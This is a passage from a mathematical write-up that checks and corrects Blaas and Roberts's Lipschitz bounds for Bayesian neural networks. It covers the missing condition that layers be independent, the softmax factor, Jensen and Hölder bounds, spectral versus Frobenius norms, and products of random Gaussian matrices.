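The product bound holds for any network with fixed weights, so it holds for each draw from a Bayesian network. But a Bayesian network classifies with the average of its draws. In their Proposition 1, Blaas and Roberts extend the bound to this average. They consider the expected probability of a single class $c$,

$$g(x)=\int f^c(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

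where $p$ is "some probability density function" over the weights and biases. If every activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most $k$, the proposition claims that

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le k^D\prod_{l=1}^{D}\mathbb E\|W_l\|\;\|x-x'\|.$$

With ReLU, $k=1$ and the bound is the product of the layers' expected norms, so one can work out each layer's expected norm separately. However, the last step of the proof needs a condition that the proposition leaves out, and the formula also requires two smaller corrections.

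### The proof line by line

The difference between two averages is the average of the differences, provided that each draw is applied to both inputs:

$$g(x)-g(x')=\int\big(f^c(x\mid\theta)-f^c(x'\mid\theta)\big)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Nothing is lost so far. The proof then moves the absolute value inside the integral:

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le\int\big|f^c(x\mid\theta)-f^c(x'\mid\theta)\big|\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

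This discards any cancellation between draws, such as that between two equally likely draws with slopes 3 and $-3$, whose average is flat.

Next, the proof applies the product bound to each draw, replacing the difference in outputs with $k^D\prod_l\|W_l\|\,\|x-x'\|$. This step keeps all the looseness of the product bound for a single network and also discards information about where each draw is steep. For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely draws, each rising with slope 10 on a separate short interval and flat everywhere else. Every draw has a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the average has slope at most 0.1, because only one draw is rising at any point.

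The last line of the proof replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

$$\int\prod_{l=1}^{D}\|W_l\|\;p(\theta)\,d\theta\;=\;\prod_{l=1}^{D}\mathbb E\|W_l\|.$$

Blaas and Roberts write this as an equality and give no reason for it. The equality holds if the layers are independent, but not in general.

Stopping before this line gives a chain of inequalities that needs no independence. For the logits of a ReLU network,

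$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mathbb E f)\;\le\;\mathbb E[\mathrm{Lip}(f)]\;\le\;\mathbb E\prod_{l=1}^{D}\|W_l\|.$$

The same chain of inequalities holds for class probabilities, with an extra factor on the right for softmax. The first quantity can be zero even when the second is not. For example, the draws with slopes 3 and $-3$ average to a function with slope 0, while their Lipschitz constants average to 3. A prior centred on zero makes the two draws in such a pair equally likely, because it gives every setting of the last layer the same probability as its negative.

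The averages must also be finite, which Gaussian weights guarantee. One alternative that Cheng and colleagues tried, a Cauchy prior, has such heavy tails that the expected norm is infinite, which makes the bound useless.

### The factor for softmax

The proposition concerns a class probability, but its formula ignores softmax. Let $s_1,s_2,\dots$ be the class probabilities. When the logit of class $c$ rises slightly, its own probability rises at the rate $s_c(1-s_c)$. When the logit of another class $b$ rises, the probability of class $c$ falls at the rate $s_cs_b$. These rates form one row of the matrix of derivatives that Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, uses to study softmax as a whole. The squared length of the row is

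$$s_c^2\Big[(1-s_c)^2+\sum_{b\ne c}s_b^2\Big]\;\le\;2\,s_c^2(1-s_c)^2.$$

The inequality holds because the other probabilities add up to $1-s_c$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-s_c)^2$. Since $s_c(1-s_c)$ is never more than ¼, the length of the row is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\approx0.354.$$

With two classes, the row reaches this length when both have probability ½. With more classes, it gets arbitrarily close as two of the probabilities approach ½.

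This is the Lipschitz constant of one softmax output in Euclidean distance. If we measure the logits in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the corresponding figure is the sum of the absolute rates, $2s_c(1-s_c)$, which is at most ½. For the whole vector of probabilities, Nair proved that the constant is ½ in every $\ell_p$ norm with $p\ge1$. Many earlier papers had assumed 1, and one had reported ¼.

The other small correction is to the power of $k$, which should be the number of activations, $D-1$. The Euclidean bound for one class probability is then

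$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\,k^{D-1}\;\mathbb E\prod_{l=1}^{D}\|W_l\|\;\|x-x'\|.$$

For ReLU and tanh, $k=1$, so the power makes no difference. Including the softmax factor divides the bound by about 2.8, so leaving it out gives a valid but looser bound.

For the sigmoid, whose Lipschitz constant is ¼, the published formula can be too small even for a single fixed network. One example is a network with one hidden neuron, an incoming weight of 1, and outgoing weights of 1 and $-1$ to the two classes. Its biases are set so that both classes have probability ½ where the sigmoid is steepest. At that point, the first class's probability has a slope of ⅛. The corrected bound is also exactly ⅛, but the published formula gives $\sqrt2/16\approx0.088$.

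Neither correction affects Blaas and Roberts's comparisons between priors. Their networks use ReLU, the softmax factor is the same for every prior variance, and they measured sensitivity on the logits.

### Why the layers must be independent

Suppose the network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ has scalar weights that are either both 0 or both 2, with equal probability. For positive inputs, its slope is 0 or 4, so the expected output has slope 2. Each weight has an expected norm of 1, so the product of the expected norms is 1, which is half the slope of the expected output and therefore not an upper bound on it.

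The proposition assumes a density, but these weights have a discrete distribution. Spreading each of the two possibilities over a very narrow range gives a density with almost the same averages, so the objection still applies.

In this example, the missing softmax factor happens to hide the error when there are only two layers. If the second layer has norm 0 or 2 and leads to two class logits, the slope of the expected probability is at most $2\times0.354\approx0.71$, which is below the published bound of 1. Adding a third layer whose norm is 0 or 2 together with the others raises the expected product to $8/2=4$. With suitable biases, the expected probability then reaches a slope of $4\times0.354\approx1.41$, which exceeds the bound. Each further layer doubles the true slope but leaves the bound unchanged.

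For two layers, the error is exactly the covariance of the norms:

$$\mathbb E\big[\|W_1\|\|W_2\|\big]=\mathbb E\|W_1\|\,\mathbb E\|W_2\|+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\|W_1\|,\|W_2\|\big).$$

If the norms tend to be large together, their covariance is positive and the product of their expectations is too small. If one tends to be large when the other is small, the product is too large. For example, let the weights be $t$ and $1/t$, where $t$ is 4 or ¼ with equal probability. Their product is always 1, but each has an average of 2.125, so the product of the averages is a valid bound that is about 4.5 times larger than necessary.

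Independence between layers makes the covariance zero and justifies the step for any number of layers. Weights within the same layer can depend on each other in any way. An independent Gaussian prior and a mean-field posterior both satisfy independence between layers. These are the two cases to which Blaas and Roberts apply the proposition, so the missing condition does not undermine those uses. They also mention having begun a similar analysis of posteriors sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Those samples approximate the exact posterior, under which the layers are generally not independent.

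*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) states the condition for a comparable bound. It approximates the distribution of a random network's output with a mixture of Gaussians and tracks how the error grows from layer to layer in 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Each layer multiplies the error by at most the activation's Lipschitz constant times the root-mean-square norm of the layer's weight matrix, $\sqrt{\mathbb E\|W_l\|^2}$.

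The same rules also limit how much the entire distribution of the logits changes between two inputs. With independent layers and ReLU, it moves by at most $\prod_l\sqrt{\mathbb E\|W_l\|^2}$ times the distance between the inputs. This guarantee is stronger than a bound on the average output alone, but the bound can be larger because a root-mean-square norm is never smaller than the expected norm.

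### How data tie the layers together

Bayes' rule can make layers dependent even when the prior makes them independent. In the earlier example with two scalar weights, each weight is now independently 0 or 2 with equal probability. Before any data arrive, the slope is 4 in one quarter of the draws and 0 in the rest. If the observed data are three times as probable under slope 4 as under slope 0, the posterior gives each slope a probability of ½, and the expected output has slope 2.

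Slope 4 requires both weights to be 2. Slope 0 can come from three equally likely combinations, each with a posterior probability of ⅙. Each weight therefore equals 2 with probability $½+⅙=⅔$, so its expected norm is 4/3. The product of expected norms is $16/9\approx1.78$, which is less than the true slope of 2. The proposition therefore fails, even though the prior was independent and the posterior is exact.

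The dependence arises because the data constrain only the product of the weights. Data that indicate a steep function are therefore evidence that both weights are large.

Rescaling has the opposite effect. It changes a ReLU network's weights but not its function, so all the rescaled versions fit the data equally well. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) formalizes this with a separate scaling factor for each hidden neuron. As these factors change, one layer's weights grow while the next layer's shrink, as in the example of $t$ and $1/t$.

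A Gaussian prior limits this trade-off but does not remove it. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, work through the simplest case, a network without activations that computes $w_1w_2x$. For a given product $\beta=w_1w_2$,

$$\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)\ge|\beta|,$$

with equality only when $|w_1|=|w_2|=\sqrt{|\beta|}$. The prior favours small squared weights, so it favours this balanced version. Other versions remain possible, and when the prior is not too strong, the posterior density of the two weights has the shape of a butterfly.

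Widening the network to $M$ hidden neurons makes its slope $\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. Conditional on a perfect fit with slope $\beta$, every weight has a mean of zero, because flipping the signs of both of a neuron's weights changes nothing. The variance of each weight approaches the prior variance as $M$ grows, and the covariance between a neuron's two weights is $\beta/M$.

The layers of a wide network cannot be treated as almost independent, because the $M$ covariances add up to $\beta$, the whole learned slope. If the layers were independent and their weights still had mean zero, the expected output would be zero, so everything this network has learned comes from the dependence between its layers.

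For the bound, though, only the dependence between the norms matters, and it can be much weaker. The covariance of two random quantities is at most the product of their standard deviations. If each of two norms has a standard deviation of 2% of its average, replacing the expected product with the product of expectations introduces an error of at most 0.04%. In the example where both weights are 0 or 2, the standard deviation is as large as the average, which allows an error of a factor of two, and the actual error is that large. The missing condition is therefore most serious when norms vary widely between draws, for instance when a posterior divides its probability between networks with small weights and networks with large ones.

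### Two bounds that need no independence

The simplest remedy is to keep the expected product of the layer norms. One can estimate it by sampling networks from the posterior, multiplying the layer norms within each network, and averaging the products.

In practice, Blaas and Roberts predict with the mean of 100 sampled networks. The Lipschitz constant of that mean is at most the average of the 100 products of layer norms, whatever distribution the networks came from, so for this predictor the average is a guaranteed bound and not only an estimate. Averaging each layer's norm over the sample before multiplying would not give the same guarantee, because the norms can be correlated within the sample by chance.

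If only the distribution of each layer is known, Hölder's inequality gives a bound:

$$\mathbb E\prod_{l=1}^{D}\|W_l\|\;\le\;\prod_{l=1}^{D}\big(\mathbb E\|W_l\|^D\big)^{1/D}.$$

To prove it, divide each norm by its own factor on the right and call the result $a_l$, so that $\mathbb E\,a_l^D=1$. (If a factor is zero, that layer is always zero and so are both sides.) The geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean, which gives

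$$\prod_{l=1}^{D}a_l\le\frac1D\sum_{l=1}^{D}a_l^D.$$

The right-hand side has an average of 1, so the left-hand side has an average of at most 1. Multiplying the factors back in gives the inequality.

The table compares the two approaches on the examples so far.

| Weights | Expected product | Product of expectations | Hölder bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both 0 or both 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Three, all 0 or all 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
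| Two, independent prior, after seeing data | 2 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| $t$ and $1/t$ | 1 | 4.52 | 8.03 |

Hölder's bound is exact when the norms rise and fall in proportion, which is also when the product of expectations fails worst. It is very loose when the norms offset each other.

For two layers, this bound equals the product of root-mean-square norms that Adams and colleagues use, so their product bounds the expected product even without independence. For three layers, their product can be too small. If three weights are all 0 or all 2 with equal probability, each has a root-mean-square norm of $\sqrt2$, and the product of these norms is about 2.83, while the expected product is 4.

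The gap between Hölder's bound and the product of expectations depends on how much the norms vary. The networks in Blaas and Roberts's experiments have four weight matrices. If each norm were roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2% of its average, Hölder's bound would be about 0.24% larger than the product of expectations. If the standard deviation were 20% of the average, the bound would be about 24% larger. Hölder's bound also requires the $D$-th power of each norm to have a finite average, which rules out some heavy-tailed distributions whose expected norms are finite.

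### Bounds that hold for most draws

Another approach is to choose a limit $C_l$ for each layer so that the probability of any norm exceeding its limit is at most a small $\delta$. This holds if the layers' separate probabilities of exceeding their limits add up to at most $\delta$, even if the norms are not independent.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, take this route. They write each weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two thin matrices with Gaussian entries, which reduces the number of parameters. If $A$ has $h$ rows, $r$ columns and entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with probability at least $1-\delta_A$,

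$$\|A\|_2\le\|\mathbb E A\|_2+c_1\sigma(\sqrt h+\sqrt r)+c_2\sigma\sqrt{\log(2/\delta_A)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. Greater confidence is cheap. Reducing $\delta_A$ from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the last term by only about two thirds.

Among draws that respect the limits, the product bound is at most $\prod_lC_l$, and so is the Lipschitz constant of their average. The remaining draws are the difficulty, because Gaussian weights have no maximum and even rare draws can add a lot to the slope of the average. If one draw in a thousand has a slope of 10,000, it can add 10.

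Toure and Stephens study how well a network's performance on training data carries over to new data. They split the predictor into the average over ordinary draws and the average over rare ones, and assume the loss is convex and lies between 0 and 1. By convexity, the loss of the combined prediction is at most the weighted average of the two losses, so the rare draws add at most $\delta$.

They state this assumption for a loss defined on all possible output vectors, where it is too strong because a convex function that stays between 0 and 1 on that whole space must be constant. The argument works if the outputs are class probabilities, because these lie in a bounded region, where a convex loss can stay between 0 and 1 without being constant.

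They also suggest cutting off the distribution at the limits, or shrinking any sampled matrix that exceeds them. Both ensure that the limits always hold, but they change the weight distribution and therefore the predictor.

For robustness, the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 is enough, and the loss does not come into it. A rare draw can change a class probability by at most 1, so for a ReLU network

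$$|g(x)-g(x')|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\prod_{l=1}^{D}C_l\;\|x-x'\|+\delta.$$

The $\delta$ term remains however close the two inputs are, so this is not a Lipschitz bound. It can still limit the effect of an attack with a fixed budget. With $\delta=0.01$, the rare draws can shift the expected probability of a class by at most one percentage point, no matter how large their weights are. The inequality holds even for a Cauchy prior, where the expected norms are infinite.

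## Bounding expected norms with Jensen's inequality

If the layers are independent, the bound on the average network is a product of expected norms, $\mathbb E\|W_1\|\cdots\mathbb E\|W_D\|$. Blaas and Roberts bound this product by switching to the Frobenius norm and applying Jensen's inequality, which gives an expression in the means and variances of the weights.

### The formula

Let $W$ be a weight matrix with $C$ entries. Entry $w_{ij}$ has mean $\mu_{ij}$ and variance $\alpha^2$, and $M$ is the matrix of means. A variance is the average square minus the squared average, so $\mathbb E\,w_{ij}^2=\mu_{ij}^2+\alpha^2$. Therefore

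$$\mathbb E\|W\|_F=\mathbb E\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\,w_{ij}^2}=\sqrt{\|M\|_F^2+C\alpha^2}.$$

For a mean-field posterior with variances $s_{ij}^2$, the same steps give

$$\mathbb E\|W\|_F\le\sqrt{\|M\|_F^2+\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}^2}.$$

Neither version requires the weights to be Gaussian or independent within the layer. Both use the fact that the expected squared length of a random vector equals the squared length of its mean plus its expected squared distance from that mean. Vershynin (2025) sets this identity as an exercise in *High-Dimensional Probability*.

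For example, if the means are the four entries of the earlier matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, whose squared Frobenius norm is 50, and $\alpha^2=1$, then the bound is $\sqrt{50+4\cdot 1}=\sqrt{54}\approx7.35$.

Applying Jensen's inequality to the square root gives the upper bound that a Lipschitz bound requires, because the square root's graph bends downwards. A norm is convex (its graph never bends downwards), so applying the inequality directly to the norm gives a lower bound, $\mathbb E\|W\|\ge\|M\|$. In the example, the expected norm lies between $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$ and 7.35.

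### How little the inequality loses

The gap between $\mathbb E\|W\|_F^2$ and $(\mathbb E\|W\|_F)^2$ is the variance of the norm. For independent Gaussian weights this variance is at most $\alpha^2$, however many weights there are. The reason is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of any function of independent Gaussians whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The Frobenius norm is such a function of the matrix entries. Hence

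$$\sqrt{\|M\|_F^2+(C-1)\alpha^2}\;\le\;\mathbb E\|W\|_F\;\le\;\sqrt{\|M\|_F^2+C\alpha^2}.$$

*The dimension-free structure of nonhomogeneous random matrices* (Latała, van Handel and Youssef, 2017) uses the same step to control the lengths of a matrix's rows. In the two-by-two example, the step narrows the range to between 7.28 and 7.35. For a layer with 320 weights of mean zero and variance 1, the range is 17.86 to 17.89.

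The bound from Jensen's inequality is only slightly above the average norm because the norm of a large random matrix varies little from draw to draw. With 320 such weights, the norm has a standard deviation of about 0.7, or 4% of its average, and the bound exceeds the average by about 0.08%. With 25,088 weights, it exceeds the average by about 0.001%.

The bound is loosest for a single weight. If $w$ has mean zero, then $\mathbb E|w|\approx0.80\,\alpha$, while the bound is $\alpha$. A large layer can behave like a single weight if one variance is much larger than all the others, or if the weights depend strongly on each other. If every weight equals the same Gaussian number $z$, the norm is $\sqrt C\,|z|$, and its average is again about 80% of the bound. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* proves that for zero-mean Gaussian weights with equal variances, the average norm is never a smaller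 fraction of the bound than this, whatever the dependence between the weights.

### Does the expected norm grow with the variance?

Blaas and Roberts's Proposition 2 states that, for Gaussian layers with means $M_l$ and a common variance $\alpha^2$, the product of expected norms decreases when either $\alpha^2$ or the norms $\|M_l\|$ decrease. Their proof consists only of deriving the formula above.

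The formula increases with $\alpha^2$, but it is only an upper bound, so this does not show that the expected norm increases too. The proof also covers only the Frobenius norm, and refers to "standard matrix norm equivalencies" for the others. These equivalences keep two norms within a constant factor of each other, but one norm can still increase while the other decreases. For example, changing a diagonal matrix's entries from $(3,0)$ to $(2.5,2.5)$ raises its Frobenius norm from 3 to about 3.54 but lowers its spectral norm from 3 to 2.5.

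The claim about $\alpha^2$ is nevertheless true, in every norm, and a short argument proves it. Write the layer as $M+\alpha Z$, where $Z$ is random noise with a symmetric distribution, so that $Z$ and $-Z$ are equally likely. Define

$$h(\alpha)=\mathbb E\|M+\alpha Z\|.$$

This function is convex, because the triangle inequality makes $\|M+\alpha Z\|$ convex in $\alpha$ for each value of $Z$, and averaging preserves convexity. It is also even, $h(-\alpha)=h(\alpha)$, because the noise is symmetric. Now take $0\le\alpha<\beta$. Since $\alpha$ lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, it is a weighted average of the two:

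$$\alpha=\frac{\beta+\alpha}{2\beta}\,\beta+\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2\beta}\,(-\beta).$$

Convexity then gives

$$h(\alpha)\le\frac{\beta+\alpha}{2\beta}\,h(\beta)+\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2\beta}\,h(-\beta)=h(\beta).$$

The expected norm therefore cannot decrease as $\alpha$ grows, but it can stay constant for some kinds of noise. For example, a single weight equal to $3+\alpha$ or $3-\alpha$ with equal probability has an expected absolute value of 3 until $\alpha$ exceeds 3. With Gaussian noise, the expected norm strictly increases because the noise is occasionally large enough to outweigh any mean.

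Tropp (2025), in *Comparison theorems for the minimum eigenvalue of a random positive-semidefinite matrix*, proves a similar result for separate variances. Raising the variances of a Gaussian matrix, with its mean fixed, never lowers the expectation of a convex function of the matrix. The noisier matrix has the same distribution as the original plus independent noise of mean zero. By Jensen's inequality, adding this noise cannot lower the function's average for any given value of the original. Tropp's proposition is about self-adjoint matrices, which include real symmetric ones, but a weight matrix is usually rectangular. van Handel (2016), in *Structured Random Matrices*, describes the standard remedy, which is to put $W$ and its transpose in opposite corners of a larger symmetric matrix that has zeros elsewhere and the same spectral norm as $W$.

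For a prior centred on zero, this repair is unnecessary because $\mathbb E\|\alpha Z\|$ equals $\alpha\,\mathbb E\|Z\|$. It matters when the means are nonzero, as they generally are after training.

Even the repaired proposition describes only the bound, which can rise while the true sensitivity of the average network falls. Suppose a classifier gives one of two classes the probability $\sigma(wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Let $w$ and $b$ be independent Gaussians with means 1 and 0 and variance $\alpha^2$. Without noise, the expected probability has a Lipschitz constant of 0.25. At $\alpha=1$, the expected norm $\mathbb E|w|$ rises from 1 to 1.17, but the Lipschitz constant falls to about 0.21. The random bias puts the steep part of the sigmoid in a different place in each draw, so the average curve is flatter.

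### Dependence on the means

The second half of Proposition 2, that the bound grows with $\|M_l\|$, is correct for the expected Frobenius norm. Independent Gaussian noise with equal variances has the same distribution after any rotation of the vector of weights. We can therefore rotate the means so that only one is nonzero, with value $\|M\|_F$, without changing the expected norm. Applying the convexity argument to the size of that mean shows that the expected norm cannot decrease as $\|M\|_F$ grows.

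Neither norm of $M$ determines the expected spectral norm. The table shows three two-by-two diagonal mean matrices, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each of the four entries.

| Diagonal of $M$ | $\lVert M\rVert_F$ | $\lVert M\rVert_2$ | $\mathbb E\lVert W\rVert_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01, 0 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 3.54 | 2.5 | 2.59 |
| 3, 3 | 4.24 | 3 | 3.09 |

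The second matrix has a larger Frobenius norm of the means than the first, but a smaller expected spectral norm. The third has a smaller spectral norm of the means than the first, but a larger expected spectral norm. When a matrix stretches two directions equally, noise can raise its spectral norm by stretching either one further.

A weaker statement survives in every norm. Multiplying the whole mean matrix by a number above 1 cannot lower the expected norm, and multiplying it by zero cannot raise it. Together with the triangle inequality, this gives

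$$\max\big(\|M\|,\ \alpha\,\mathbb E\|Z\|\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\|M+\alpha Z\|\;\le\;\|M\|+\alpha\,\mathbb E\|Z\|.$$

The sum on the right is at most twice the true value. Latała and colleagues prove a version with a factor of three for noise that has mean zero but need not be symmetric. We can therefore bound the expected spectral norm by computing $\|M\|_2$ and bounding the expected norm of the noise alone.

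### The price of the Frobenius norm

Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm costs far more than Jensen's inequality does. Let $Z$ be an $m\times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance 1. Gordon's theorem, which Vershynin (2010) presents in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, states that

$$\mathbb E\|Z\|_2\le\sqrt m+\sqrt n .$$

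With variance $\alpha^2$ the bound is $\alpha(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)$, whereas the Frobenius norm is about $\alpha\sqrt{mn}$.

The proof compares two random functions of vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1. The first is $v^\top Zu$, whose maximum is the spectral norm of $Z$. The second is $g^\top u+h^\top v$, where $g$ and $h$ are independent Gaussian vectors with $n$ and $m$ entries of variance 1. When $(u,v)$ changes to $(u',v')$, the mean squared change is $2-2ab$ for the first function and $4-2a-2b$ for the second, where $a=u^\top u'$ and $b=v^\top v'$. The second change is larger by $2(1-a)(1-b)$, which is never negative.

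Slepian's inequality bounds the expected maximum of one Gaussian process by that of another if the first changes no more than the second, in mean square, between every pair of points. The maximum of $g^\top u+h^\top v$ over unit vectors $u$ and $v$ is $\|g\|_2+\|h\|_2$, and Jensen's inequality bounds its expected value by $\sqrt n+\sqrt m$.

This bound is nearly tight for large matrices. By the Bai–Yin law, the ratio of the norm to $\sqrt m+\sqrt n$ approaches 1 as both dimensions grow in a fixed proportion. Individual draws also stay near the average. The probability that $\|Z\|_2$ exceeds $\sqrt m+\sqrt n+t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is about 1% for $t=3$.

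The Frobenius norm is larger because its square is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's singular values, which are its stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. A $32\times784$ Gaussian matrix has 32 singular values. Gordon's theorem also bounds the smallest, and together the two bounds place the expected smallest and largest between $28-5.7=22.3$ and $28+5.7=33.7$. If each singular value is about 28, the Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{32\times28^2}\approx158$, although the matrix stretches no vector by a factor of much more than 34.

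For a square layer of width $n$, the Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt n/2$ times the spectral bound, or about 16 times at width 1,000. Scaling the prior variance with the width, as modellers often do, does not change this ratio. With $\alpha^2=1/n$, the spectral bound is 2 at any width, but the Frobenius norm is still about $\sqrt n$.

Separate variances make the spectral norm harder to bound. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, needed such a bound for a training penalty. For noise $G$ with standard deviations $s_{ij}$, the inequality that Zhang and colleagues use is

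$$\mathbb E\|W\|_2\le\|M\|_2+c\Big(\max_i\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j s_{ij}^2}+\max_j\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i s_{ij}^2}+\mathbb E\max_{i,j}|G_{ij}|\Big).$$

The part in brackets came from a conjecture, but Latała and colleagues had already proved a result that implies it. They showed that for a matrix with independent, mean-zero Gaussian entries, the expected spectral norm is of the same order as the expected length of the longest row or column.

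The constant $c$ has no stated value, so the inequality shows how the norm scales but does not give a number. Tropp's result offers a cruder bound that does. Raising every variance to the largest one in the layer, $s_{\max}^2$, cannot lower the expected norm, so

$$\mathbb E\|W\|_2\le\|M\|_2+s_{\max}(\sqrt m+\sqrt n).$$

This works well if the variances are similar, but a single very uncertain weight can spoil it.

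### A four-layer example

Blaas and Roberts's network takes a 784-pixel image, passes it through hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 neurons, and outputs 10 logits. With a zero-mean prior of variance $\alpha^2=1$, the bounds for its four weight matrices are as follows.

| Weight matrix | Entries | Spectral bound, $\sqrt m+\sqrt n$ | Frobenius bound, $\sqrt{mn}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32\times784$ | 25,088 | 33.66 | 158.39 |
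| $64\times32$ | 2,048 | 13.66 | 45.25 |
| $32\times64$ | 2,048 | 13.66 | 45.25 |
| $10\times32$ | 320 | 8.82 | 17.89 |
| Product | | about 55,000 | about 5.8 million |

Both products bound the Lipschitz constant of the expected logits in Euclidean distance, but the Frobenius product is about 105 times larger. Jensen's inequality accounts for almost none of this gap, since the exact product of the expected Frobenius norms is only 0.1% below the Jensen bound of 5.8 million.

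Changing the prior variance multiplies every weight by the same factor, so each layer's bound is proportional to $\alpha$ and the product over $D$ layers is proportional to $\alpha^D$. With four layers, the product is proportional to the square of the variance, so cutting the variance to a tenth cuts both bounds to a hundredth, as the four variances that Blaas and Roberts tested illustrate.

| Prior variance $\alpha^2$ | Spectral product | Frobenius product |
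|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 580 |
| 0.1 | 550 | 58,000 |
| 1 | 55,000 | 5.8 million |
| 10 | 5.5 million | 580 million |

In a ten-layer network, the same cut in variance would divide the bound by 100,000, so much of the prior variance's apparent effect on the bound comes from depth.

This scaling holds only when the means are zero. Blaas and Roberts remark that the bound for a layer with nonzero means levels off at $\|M\|$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. For example, a layer with 320 weights and $\|M\|_F=10$ has a Frobenius bound of 20.5 at $\alpha^2=1$, 11.5 at $\alpha^2=0.1$ and 10.2 at $\alpha^2=0.01$. The first tenfold cut in $\alpha^2$ divides the bound by 1.8 and the second by 1.1, whereas each would divide it by 3.2 if the means were zero.

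### Converting to the $\ell_\infty$ norm

Attacks on images often have an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so it is useful to have a bound in that norm too. The cost depends on where one converts. Applying the inequality $\|W\|_\infty\le\sqrt n\,\|W\|_2$ to every layer of the example multiplies the bound by

$$\sqrt{784\times32\times64\times32}=7{,}168.$$

The spectral product becomes about 400 million and the Frobenius product about 42 billion.

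Converting between norms once for the whole network, rather than at each layer, reduces the conversion factor from 7,168 to 28. The Euclidean length of a change to the input is at most $\sqrt{784}=28$ times its largest entry, and the largest change in any logit is at most the Euclidean length of the change in all the logits. The resulting bounds are about 1.6 million from the spectral product and 160 million from the Frobenius product.

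Using the $\ell_\infty$ operator norm from the start gives a worse bound for these matrices. That norm is the largest row sum of absolute values, and the expected sum for a single row of $n$ entries is already about $0.80\,n$. The product of the expected $\ell_\infty$ norms is therefore at least 20.8 million, more than 13 times the figure from converting the spectral product once. The bound is loose because a row sum counts all the entries as pushing in the same direction, and with random signs a single input change can rarely achieve this in every layer.

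## How far the bound is from the truth in untrained networks

Before training, a network's weights are independent Gaussians. In wide networks, the product bound is far above the sensitivity of a single randomly drawn network, and the average output over all draws does not change with the input.

### Products of Gaussian matrices

The simplest case is a deep network without activations or biases. It multiplies its input by $W_m\cdots W_1$, so its exact Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of that product, while the product bound multiplies the separate norms. Let the matrices be square, with $n$ rows and independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$. Each norm approaches 2 as $n$ grows, so the bound for ten layers approaches $2^{10}=1{,}024$. The norm of the product approaches

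$$\sqrt{\frac{11^{11}}{10^{10}}}\approx5.34.$$

This formula comes from the squared singular values of the product. *Product of Ginibre matrices* (Penson and Życzkowski, 2011) derives the exact density of their limiting distribution, the Fuss–Catalan distribution, which for $m$ matrices extends from 0 to $(m+1)^{m+1}/m^m$. That paper uses complex matrices, but *Distribution of Linear Statistics of Singular Values* (2014) gives the same limit for matrices with independent real entries, as in random neural networks. The limiting distribution would be the same even if one squared singular value lay far above this range. *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value* (Nait Saada and Naderi, 2024) rules this out for Gaussian matrices by showing that the largest squared singular value converges to the top of the range.

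| Number of matrices | Product of the norms | Norm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.34 |
| 100 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 16.5 |

The two columns differ because successive layers stretch different directions most. Let $v$ be the unit vector that $W_1$ stretches most, so that $W_1v$ has length 2. A Gaussian matrix with this variance roughly preserves the length of any vector chosen independently of it. Since $W_2$ is independent of $W_1$, the vector $W_2W_1v$ also has length about 2, not 4. Some other directions are stretched more in total, although neither layer stretches them by its maximum, and the largest total stretch is 2.60.

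The comparison that proves Gordon's theorem also shows how slowly the norm grows. For a fixed matrix $A$ and a new Gaussian matrix $W$, it gives

$$\mathbb E\|AW\|_2\le\|A\|_2+\frac{\|A\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $A$ is a product of earlier layers, its expected squared Frobenius norm is $n$, so by Jensen's inequality the last term is at most 1 on average. Each further layer therefore adds at most 1 to the expected norm but doubles the product bound. For ten layers, the expected norm is at most 11 at any width.

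The limit in the table grows more slowly still, roughly as $\sqrt{e(m+1)}$. *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) derives from this that the average growth factor per layer tends to 1 as the product gets deeper. The factor is 1.18 for ten layers and 1.03 for a hundred.

With Frobenius norms, which are about $\sqrt n$ per matrix, the product for ten layers of width 1,000 is about $10^{15}$.

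Depth alone does not cause this looseness. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, 2017) discusses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A linear network of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of 1 at any depth, and its product bound is also 1.

### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

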